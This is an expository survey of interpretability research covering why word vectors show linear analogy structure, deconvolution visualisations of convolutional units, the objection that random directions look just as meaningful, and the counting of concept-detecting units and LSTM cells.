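In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common. The factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is a strength between 0 and 1.

Suppose a language has four words, including "king", and two attributes, gender with strength 0.5 and royalty with strength 0.8. The factors for each word are as follows.

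| Pair | Gender factor | Royalty factor | Product | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| king, man | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| king, woman | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The logarithm in PMI turns the product into a sum, so each attribute makes its own separate contribution. If two words have the values a and b on an attribute, its contribution is a constant plus γ · a · b, where

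γ = ½ ln [ (1 + s) / (1 − s) ]

For gender this coefficient is ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55, and for royalty it is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. Writing g for gender and r for royalty, the PMI of two words is

PMI = constant + 0.55 · g · g′ + 1.10 · r · r′

The constant is the same for all words and can be dropped. What remains is the product of two short vectors, because each word can have the coordinates √0.55 · g and √1.10 · r:

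man = (−0.74, −1.05)

woman = (0.74, −1.05)

king = (−0.74, 1.05)

queen = (0.74, 1.05)

The vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are the corners of a rectangle. Going from "man" to "woman" adds 1.48 to the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and so does going from "king" to "queen". So king − man + woman is (0.74, 1.05), which is exactly the vector for "queen".

Without the logarithm this fails. Multiplying out the two factors gives

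(1 + 0.5 · g · g′)(1 + 0.8 · r · r′) = 1 + 0.5 · g · g′ + 0.8 · r · r′ + 0.4 · (g · r)(g′ · r′)

The last term is an interaction, and reproducing it takes an extra coordinate that depends jointly on gender and royalty. This coordinate rises from "king" to "queen" but falls from "man" to "woman", which lowers the cosine between the two gender offsets from 1 to 0.11. Vectors with very few dimensions can avoid this by omitting the interaction, since compression keeps the strongest patterns first. But when attributes differ in strength, compression keeps an interaction of strength 0.4 before a third attribute of strength 0.3, so vectors with enough dimensions for all the attributes also include the interaction.

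With the logarithm, the result holds for any number of attributes of any strength, even when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. Each word's vector is a fixed starting point plus one fixed step per attribute, so it is affine in the attributes. Eight attributes distinguish 256 words, but nine directions are enough to describe their PMI table.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues counted how often pairs of 10,000 words occur together in Wikipedia, built vectors directly from the strongest patterns in the resulting table, and tested them on the Google analogy questions. Vectors based on the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio were more accurate on average than vectors based on the ratio itself. Their accuracy rose as the vectors had more dimensions and then levelled off, broadly as in simulations of the model.

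The model also assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which is false. To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated a language with 12 attributes, deleted 85% of its words at random and added noise to the remaining counts. The deletions removed about 98% of the table of counts, yet the analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 numbers. This is because the patterns that encode attributes draw on every word in the vocabulary, while random errors mostly cancel out.

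The same reasoning explains an odd result from 2020. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos took all the word pairs that were examples of a relation, such as "king" and "queen", and removed from a corpus every sentence that contained both words of a pair. The analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues did something similar to the Wikipedia table by setting the cells for such pairs to zero, one family of analogies at a time, and accuracy hardly fell. The offset between "king" and "queen" depends on how each occurs with all the other words, so how often they occur together makes little difference. In a model with eight attributes, the pairs that differ only in gender fill just 256 of the table's 65,536 cells.

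This is the most persuasive evidence for the theory, because a direct link between the two words would have been the obvious rival explanation. The theory may also explain why grammatical offsets are the most consistent. Making a noun plural probably changes which words appear near it in much the same way whatever the noun means, while the relation between an animal and its sound has a less uniform effect. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that real words are messier than their model. For example, "bank" has several meanings, each of which appears near different words, and some attributes are nested inside others.

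### How training finds the directions

The attribute model describes a table and its strongest patterns, but word2vec never builds the table or extracts patterns from it explicitly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, closed most of this gap. They replaced word2vec's training error with a polynomial that matches it closely while the vectors are small, gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. These changes allowed them to solve the course of training with pen and paper. The simplified model turns out to fit a slightly different table:

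M*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) ]

For words that occur together about as often as chance, this nearly equals PMI. At three times chance it is 1, compared with 1.10 for PMI. For words that never meet, it is −2, while PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to PMI spends much of its effort on pairs that almost never occur together, and M* avoids this. With vectors of 200 numbers and 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the scores on the Google questions were:

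| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Direct compression of M* | 66.3% |
| Direct compression of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct compression of PMI | 8.4% |

These results largely answer the question that Levy and Goldberg left open. Word2vec ends up close to the strongest patterns of M*, which differ from those of the PMI table.

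The solution also gives the order of learning. If the vectors start out very small, each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to emerge is roughly

(1/λ) · ln(λ / s₀²)

where λ is the pattern's strength and s₀ its tiny initial size. A pattern twice as strong appears in about half the time. The model therefore learns one linear subspace after another, and the error falls in steps. Training runs of the simplified model matched these predictions, and word2vec itself behaved similarly, with some mixing between patterns.

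The first few patterns have recognisable topics. The words closest to the first are personal names like Jones and Scott, those closest to the second include "government" and "council", and those closest to the third include "located" and "adjacent". These correspond to biography, government and geography, all common subjects on Wikipedia. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words have no obvious theme.

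Karkada and colleagues found that the offsets for a relation like gender or tense are concentrated on a handful of the strongest patterns, rather than on a single pattern specific to that relation. For pairs like "went" and "going", several of these patterns related to history or change over time. Each offset behaved like a shared signal plus random noise, and relations with a stronger signal had higher analogy scores. This fits the earlier findings that two offsets of the same relation are far from parallel and that averaging ten of them helps.

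Their analysis also implies that any meaning in word vectors lies in directions. The training error depends only on dot products between vectors, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it. No single number in a word vector therefore has special status or a reason to mean anything by itself. The argument doesn't carry over to the units of an image network, because the rectifier acts on each unit separately and a rotation would change the result.

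### How far the account reaches into transformers

Current language models are transformers, networks that recompute each word's vector at every layer using the words around it. They learn from much more than pair counts, so the theory doesn't apply to them directly, but work from 2026 shows that some of its predictions still hold for transformers.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended the theory to continuous properties, such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that when co-occurrence has this symmetry, the word vectors for the months form a circle, with smaller ripples in further dimensions. Historical years form an open curve for the same reason. The predicted shapes matched those of word vectors trained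 on Wikipedia and of the internal vectors of large language models.

The months' vectors still formed a circle even when every count of two months occurring together was erased and each vector had 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Words like "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the seasons to put the months in order, which parallels the king and queen result. A month's place on the circle takes two directions to describe, so a feature of this kind is not a single line. In transformers, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer when the context shows that "May" is a month, an effect the theory leaves out.

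*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) did the same for categories within categories. Words that are close together in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, tend to occur together more often. Nava and Wyart derived from this that the strongest patterns should separate broad groups first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Vectors from word2vec and from Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, both matched this prediction much better than shuffled vectors did.

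Park and colleagues had argued that a language model should represent "bird" as "animal" plus a step at right angles to it, so that the model can change the kind of animal without changing the fact that it is one. Nava and Wyart reproduced the near-right angles from co-occurrence statistics alone, so the angles are not evidence that the model needs them for this purpose. However, they tested only the Gemma vectors that convert the network's final state into a score for each possible next word. This is the part of a transformer where a theory of word vectors is most likely to work, because it has one fixed vector per word, as word2vec does. How training produces the structure in a transformer remains open.

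A third line of work drops the word counts altogether. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks that learn about objects with two properties, shape and colour. They measured the cosine between the direction from circle to square among red objects and the same direction among blue ones, which is the same comparison as between the gender offsets for royals and for commoners. For a simple network without non-linear functions, they solved its whole course during training. It ends at

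α = (1 − √(ν_x · ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x · ν_y))

Here ν is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone, measured in the inputs (ν_x) and in the desired outputs (ν_y). If both are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. If either is zero, the cosine is 1, so training targets without the interaction can produce parallel directions even when the inputs contain it. Greater depth improves the alignment, but non-linear functions weaken it. Yang and colleagues found evidence of the weakening in Gemma 4 and in DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Their result shows that linear structure can have sources other than word statistics, and that we should expect it to be only approximate in real networks.

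### Directions that the text makes likely

These explanations strengthen the case that the directions exist. A gender direction found in one set of vectors could be an accident of that training run or an artifact of how the test is scored. The direction is much harder to dismiss when a theory derives it from measurable properties of text and correctly predicts that it will survive the removal of the word pairs that illustrate it.

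They also make the directions less surprising, and so less informative about neural networks. Any method that compresses word counts in roughly the right way should find them, and compressing M* directly does about as well as word2vec without training a network. The fact that a direction comes from the text also doesn't show that a larger model uses it. Nava and Wyart conclude that this kind of organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful.

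## Pictures of convolutional units in 2013 and the random-direction objection

Individual units in an image network may have meanings of their own, unlike the individual numbers in a word vector. Beyond the first layer, though, their weights can't be viewed as pictures of what they detect. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to trace a unit's activation back to the pixels. Weeks later, a group that included Fergus argued that the images that activate a unit most strongly give no reason to treat that unit as special.

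### From one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network very similar to Krizhevsky and colleagues' on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Their network has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer below. Three of the convolutional layers end with max pooling, which shrinks a unit's map of responses by keeping only the largest value in each small block of positions.

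To the trained network they attached a second one that runs in reverse, called a deconvolutional network. It learns nothing of its own and reuses the trained weights. To see what excites a unit, one takes a photograph to which it responds strongly and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network, recording which position held the maximum in every pooled block. These records are called switches.
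2. Keep the one activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool. If a block held 1, 5, 0 and 2, pooling kept the 5, so the returning value goes to the place where the 5 was and the other three places get zero.
4. Rectify, which means replacing negative values with zero, since the activations being reconstructed are never negative.
5. Filter, by sending the values down through the weights that carried them up.
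6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer, skipping the unpooling where there was no pooling, until the values reach the pixels.

On the way up, unit j adds up Σ_i w_ji · y_i over the units i below it. On the way down, each lower unit i receives

r_i = Σ_j w_ji · r_j

In a convolutional layer, this means flipping every kernel vertically and horizontally. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph with some structures standing out and others faded.

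Deconvolution is very close to using backpropagation to compute the gradient of a unit's activation, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the two methods treat convolution and pooling the same way and differ only at the rectifier. There, backpropagation passes a value down if the unit was active in the forward pass, while deconvolution passes it down if the value itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) later introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both conditions. The table gives an example of each case.

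| Unit's total on the way up | Value coming down | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a footnote to the 2014 conference version, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they also tried the gradient's rule, which has a precise mathematical meaning, and found the pictures much less clear. They kept the rule that produced better-looking pictures.

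### What the pictures showed

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units in layers 2 to 5 and found each unit's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They displayed the deconvolution picture for each activation next to the patch of photograph that had caused it. Selecting the units at random prevented them from showing only the clearest cases.

Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had units for textures such as mesh, and one for printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to kinds of object, with units for dogs' faces and birds' legs. The layer 5 pictures showed whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in varying poses. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the features were "far from random, uninterpretable patterns". They also found that the lower layers settled after a few passes through the training data,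 while the upper ones took 40 to 50 passes to develop.

The deconvolution pictures seemed to add most where the patches alone were puzzling. The nine patches for one unit in layer 5 appeared to have little in common, but the grass behind the objects stood out in the deconvolution pictures, so Zeiler and Fergus inferred that the unit responds to grass. Someone who saw only the patches might have given up on interpreting the unit, or named it after something in the foreground.

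### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by sliding a grey square over a photograph. At each position of the square they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label, and the activity of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They published three examples:

- In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest unit responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the unit's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's best guess became "tennis ball".
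- In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest unit responded to lettering on the car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel.
- In a photograph of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest unit responded to faces, and the answer depended on the dog.

In each case the unit's activity fell when the square covered the region shown in its deconvolution picture. This is causal evidence, because the experimenters changed the image and measured the effect on the unit. The second and third examples also show that tracking a property is different from being used for the answer, because the most active unit was not responding to the part of the image that mattered most for the label.

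The test shows which part of a photograph causes a unit's response, but not what in that part causes it. A grey square over a dog's face hides the fur, eyes, outline and colour together. Zeiler and Fergus also mapped only one unit per photograph, so it isn't clear whether covering the face suppressed only that unit or hundreds of others as well.

In another experiment, which they left out of the conference version, they examined a whole layer at once. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared which activations rose and which fell. In layer 5, the average disagreement between photographs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. Hiding an eye therefore shifted the layer's activations in a somewhat consistent direction across dogs, much as making a noun plural shifts its word vector.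 In layer 7 the difference nearly disappeared, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the parts of the face and 0.073 for random parts. The sample is small, but the comparison has a baseline, which the pictures of single units lack.

### A better first layer

The pictures also helped reveal flaws in a network's design. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, they noticed that its first-layer kernels covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained false patterns of the kind that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely. They attributed these false patterns to the first layer's stride, since it applied its kernels only at every fourth pixel.

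Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. On validation images, their copy of the original network had the wrong first guess 40.5% of the time and missed the correct label in its top five guesses 18.1% of the time. The new network's error rates were 38.4% and 16.5%. Some of the gain may have come from the new network's denser connections in layers 3 to 5 rather than from the first-layer changes.

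This is good evidence that the pictures reveal something about a trained network, but not evidence of what any unit means. That is because the fault was in how the first layer sampled the image, and someone could spot it without knowing what any unit represented.

### Random directions look just as coherent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of interpreting a unit through the images that activate it most. Szegedy would later lead the design of InceptionV1. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer. The activation of unit i is the product φ(x)·e_i, where e_i is a list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Finding the unit's strongest image in a collection means finding

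x′ = the image x that maximises φ(x)·e_i

They replaced e_i with a random direction v, which mixes all the units in arbitrary proportions, and searched for

x′ = the image x that maximises φ(x)·v

If units are the natural carriers of meaning, the strongest images for v should be a jumble. Szegedy and colleagues ran both searches on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the MNIST test images. They repeated them on Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, usually called AlexNet, using the ImageNet validation photographs. They published four rows of images of each type for each network, with a caption for every row. These are the properties they named for AlexNet:

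| Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|
| White flowers | White, spread flowers |
| Postures | White dogs |
| Round, spiky flowers | Spread shapes |
| Round green or yellow objects | Dogs with brown heads |

The captions don't identify which column comes from single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents, and that the meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole. They drew a parallel with Mikolov's word vectors, which can be rotated without losing anything, but this isn't true of a layer with rectifiers.

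They judged the rows by eye. They didn't use independent raters who were unaware of which rows came from units, and they didn't score how coherent each row was.

### What the comparison leaves open

This result is a serious problem for anyone who names a unit after the images that activate it most strongly. A coherent set of images is evidence that a unit is special only if an arbitrary direction would be less likely to produce one. If arbitrary directions do equally well, the white flowers are not evidence that the unit is special, and infinitely many other directions in the layer could be named on the same grounds.

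A layer could still have a direction for "dog", because Szegedy and colleagues drew directions at random and did not look for the one that best tracks a given property. But a coherent set of top images can't identify that direction. The case for a gender direction among word vectors is stronger because it rests on the agreement between ten pairs of words, not on the words at one end of the direction.

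The inference from "random directions look as good" to "the meaning isn't in the units" is also doubtful. Suppose a layer has three units that respond only to flowers, dogs and wheels respectively, and each photograph excites just one of them, to a maximum of 10. Along the random direction v = (0.2, 0.9, −0.4), the photographs that most excite the flower, dog and wheel units score 2, 9 and −4. If enough dog photographs score above 2, the top images along v are all dogs, so v looks like a dog detector even though all the meaning is in single units.

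Coherent images along v could also arise without any unit having its own meaning, if the layer places similar photographs close together, as AlexNet's last hidden layer did with elephants. The top images look the same in both cases, but moderate activations could help distinguish the cases. In the example, a score of 2 along v could come from a strong example of a flower or a weak example of a dog, while a score of 2 on the dog unit could only come from a dog.

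Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), written for a reading group of statisticians, point out that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In a 2009 experiment, people given random lists of words found themes such as "related to motel service". Shalizi asked how much meaning viewers would find in the same number of randomly chosen photographs. Without that baseline, some of the coherence in the rows for both units and random directions might come from the viewer. The captions are consistent with this possibility. One describes a unit in the MNIST network as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one.

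Nine photographs out of 50,000 are 0.018% of the collection, so even someone who judged their coherence perfectly would learn little from them. They can't show, for instance, how many pictures of dogs fail to activate a "dog" unit. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. They also showed that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make AlexNet label it an ostrich. Progress on the original question required a measured score, and later researchers used one based on human labels to compare units with rotated directions.

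### How much of the picture comes from the unit

The deconvolution pictures are meant to show what in each patch excited the unit, but they answer this objection only if they are specific to that unit. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, using a method much like the random-direction test. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the switches fixed, and started the reverse pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, or from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layers.

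Mahendran and Vedaldi explained that a deconvolution picture gets its information about the unit mostly from the choice of photograph. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the images that excited a unit most, so each image was already representative of the unit before deconvolution began. The switches then carry the layout of that image back down through the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi's own deconvolution pictures were less sharp than Zeiler and Fergus's, possibly because they could not obtain the original network and had to use standard ones.

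Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why the photograph reappears. Their argument is easiest to follow for guided backpropagation in a network with random weights. Take a small patch y of the image and a large number of random kernels w. The forward pass keeps only the kernels for which w·y is positive, so each of them points at least slightly towards y. In every other direction they scatter evenly and cancel out, which leaves

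average of the kept kernels ≈ a positive constant × y

Rectifying during the backward pass gives the kernels positive coefficients, so they add up instead of cancelling. The sum over all patches is roughly the original photograph, regardless of the starting output. Deconvolution lacks the forward condition, but max pooling largely supplies it, because the largest value in a block usually comes from a position where the kernel responded positively. In a random network, deconvolution of a photograph of a cat gave only noise until pooling was added, which made the cat visible.

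Training only partly changes this. In a trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier from 2014, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, so the reconstruction is incomplete and depends on what the network has learned. But it hardly depends on the chosen output. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues found that switching between two random classes changed the deconvolution and guided backpropagation pictures far less than it changed the gradient.

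In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers, one block at a time from the top down. The gradient pictures changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. The guided backpropagation pictures looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution, but guided backpropagation shares its rule of discarding negative values on the way down through the network.

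Whether guided backpropagation passes the weight-randomisation test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different results for a random network, so it passed this version of the test. Randomising the weights is still a common check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier.

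Most of this evidence concerns class outputs, which depend on the whole photograph. A unit in layer 2 or 3 responds to only a small patch, and its own weights may affect its picture more. Mahendran and Vedaldi's test included the last convolutional layer, where the choice of unit already made little difference to the picture.

The objection most weakens the conclusion that the pictures isolate the part of each patch that excites the unit. The increase in complexity from corners to textures to objects is safer, because it is also visible in the patches, which are real photographs that activated the units. The occlusion results and the gain in accuracy don't depend on how faithful the pictures are. The interpretation of the grass unit is less secure, since the patches appeared to have little in common and only the deconvolution pictures suggested grass. Covering the grass and measuring the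 unit's response would test this interpretation directly, but the three published occlusion examples are of other units.

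## Units that match a human concept

People can't tell by looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly whether the unit is more meaningful than a random direction in activation space. A group at MIT therefore counted the units that match a human concept. It first paid people to name what activates each unit, then compared units automatically with images in which people had already labelled the objects, parts and colours.

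### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network with AlexNet's design trained to recognise places. Its training set, Places, has 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as bedroom and art gallery. The network classified 50.0% of test photographs correctly. The training labels did not identify objects, so a unit that detects beds could develop only because beds help to tell scenes apart.

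The researchers first tested whether the network's scene classifications depended on objects. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and removed the objects one by one, always choosing the one that mattered least to the correct classification, until the network got the scene wrong. At that point, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the walls in only 28%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores.

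They then looked for the part of an image that excites each unit:

1. From 200,000 images, select those that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small random patch, 11 by 11 pixels, covering a different place.
3. Run the copies through the network and record how much each patch changes the unit's activation.
4. Line up the resulting maps on the point of strongest response and average them.

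"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" extended Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test from a few examples to whole layers. It showed that units depend on smaller regions of the image than the network's design allows. A unit in the last convolutional layer can receive input from a square 195 pixels wide, but the regions that affected these units averaged about 72 pixels wide.

Zhou and colleagues used these regions to cut out the active part of each image. They showed the top 60 cut-outs for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the cut-outs that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers mixed in three images that the unit did not respond to, which workers had to reject. A unit counted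 as having a theme if more than 75% of its images fitted, and about 60% of the units in each layer did.

In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding to a different kind of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has many animal categories, had 15 units for dogs. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which the object was the best clue (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs (0.54). Detectors therefore developed mainly for objects that were useful for recognizing scenes.

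*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports how many units in each convolutional layer of the scene network had descriptions that additional raters confirmed.

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
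| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Object detectors rise from 2% of the units in the first layer to 45% in the last, which quantifies the progression from colours to objects that Zeiler and Fergus had described from pictures. But the workers did not label any random directions, so these counts can't be used to answer the objection that arbitrary mixtures of units would have produced equally convincing themes.

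### Scoring units against labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units. Their method needs images in which people have already labeled concepts, so they merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel in a black cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

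The method tests how well each unit marks out each concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this area M.
4. Compare M with the area L that people labelled with the concept, adding up the pixels over all images:

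IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, and the unit counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the images have a million pixels in total, and 20,000 of them show dogs. The threshold makes the unit mark 5,000 pixels. If 3,000 of those show dogs, the union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 pixels, and the score is

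IoU = 3,000 / 22,000 = 0.14

A unit that marked 5,000 pixels at random would include about 100 dog pixels and score 0.004. A unit that marked 5,000 dog pixels and nothing else would still score just 0.25, because it would cover only a quarter of the dog pixels. The cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, since it is about ten times chance in this example. It is still lenient, because a "dog detector" can pass by marking 1,000 dog pixels, even if the other four-fifths of the area it marks shows something else.

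Bau and colleagues partly checked the automatic labels by showing human raters the top images for units that people had found interpretable. In layer 5, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In layer 1, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the descriptions.

The labels also depend on the threshold. At the strict setting, which counts only the strongest half a percent of a unit's responses, one unit matched horses and another matched paintings. With a looser threshold, Zhou and colleagues found that both matched "brown" best. A label such as "horse" describes only the unit's strongest responses and may be wrong about the rest.

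To compare networks, the researchers counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet, an image classifier with 152 layers, had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. This count favours networks with more units, and VGG had the most concepts relative to its size. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour.

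In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. This version used a 1% threshold and a computer-vision program that marked 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

One of these units matched airplanes, with a score of 0.09. The network's training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on images from ImageNet, which was not used to train the network. Classifying an image as an airplane when the unit's activation exceeded a fixed threshold was 85.6% accurate, with airplanes and other objects weighted equally. This is better evidence than a matching score alone because it uses new images to test a prediction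 based on the label.

### Rotating a layer

Scoring every unit let Bau and colleagues test the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that units are no more meaningful than random directions. If that were true, replacing all the units in a layer with random directions should yield about as many detectors.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on Places. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 activations at each position. The rotation preserved all distances and angles, but made each new value a mixture of all the original units. These mixtures, scored in the same way, matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

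The rotation removes no information. If g is the rest of the network, multiplying by the reverse rotation Qᵀ before applying g gives exactly the original output:

g(Qᵀ · Qf(x)) = g(f(x))

Accuracy doesn't change, but that may be only because the later layers receive the original units again. Zhou and colleagues therefore froze the lower layers of a similar network and trained new upper layers on the rotated activations. These layers reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for new upper layers trained on the unrotated activations. The researchers also repeated the rotation ten times each on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

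The same work suggests that Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference because a few top images can't reveal one. For the concept "head", the top images along a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

This result contradicts the claim about random directions, at least for image networks of this kind. It doesn't show that units are the best directions, because Bau and colleagues compared them only with random ones. The alignment between units and concepts also isn't necessary for good performance. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its activations more easily during training.

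### Cells for quotation marks and line length

Researchers also found interpretable units in language models. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of Linux, an operating system. They focused on a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, short for long short-term memory, in which every unit has a memory cell. At each character, the cell's value c is updated as follows:

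c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g

Here g is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current character and its own previous state. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its value. A cell could therefore switch on at an opening quotation mark and stay on until the closing one.

Karpathy and colleagues found cells that matched human concepts. One was active inside quotations. Another tracked the length of each line, starting at a high value and gradually falling until the line ended. In a network trained on Linux source code, some cells were active inside comments, and one became more active as the code was indented further.

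Training traced the causes of errors back through only 100 characters, but the quotation cell tracked a quotation about 230 characters long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells learn from short passages first and then generalise to longer ones.

They presented these cells as selected examples, with text coloured by activation, rather than scoring every cell. Claims about what these cells respond to are still unusually easy to check, because people rarely disagree about whether, for example, a character is inside quotation marks.

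Indirect evidence also suggests that the networks use this kind of long-range information. The best network had a lower prediction error on *War and Peace* than a model based on counts of up to 20 preceding characters (1.077 against 1.195). Its advantage was greatest for special characters that depend on distant text. One would expect this if the cells matter, but the comparison doesn't test any particular cell.

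### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable, which, unlike the presence of quotation marks, has to be inferred from the text. They trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM only to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, or about 38 billion characters. Training took about a month.

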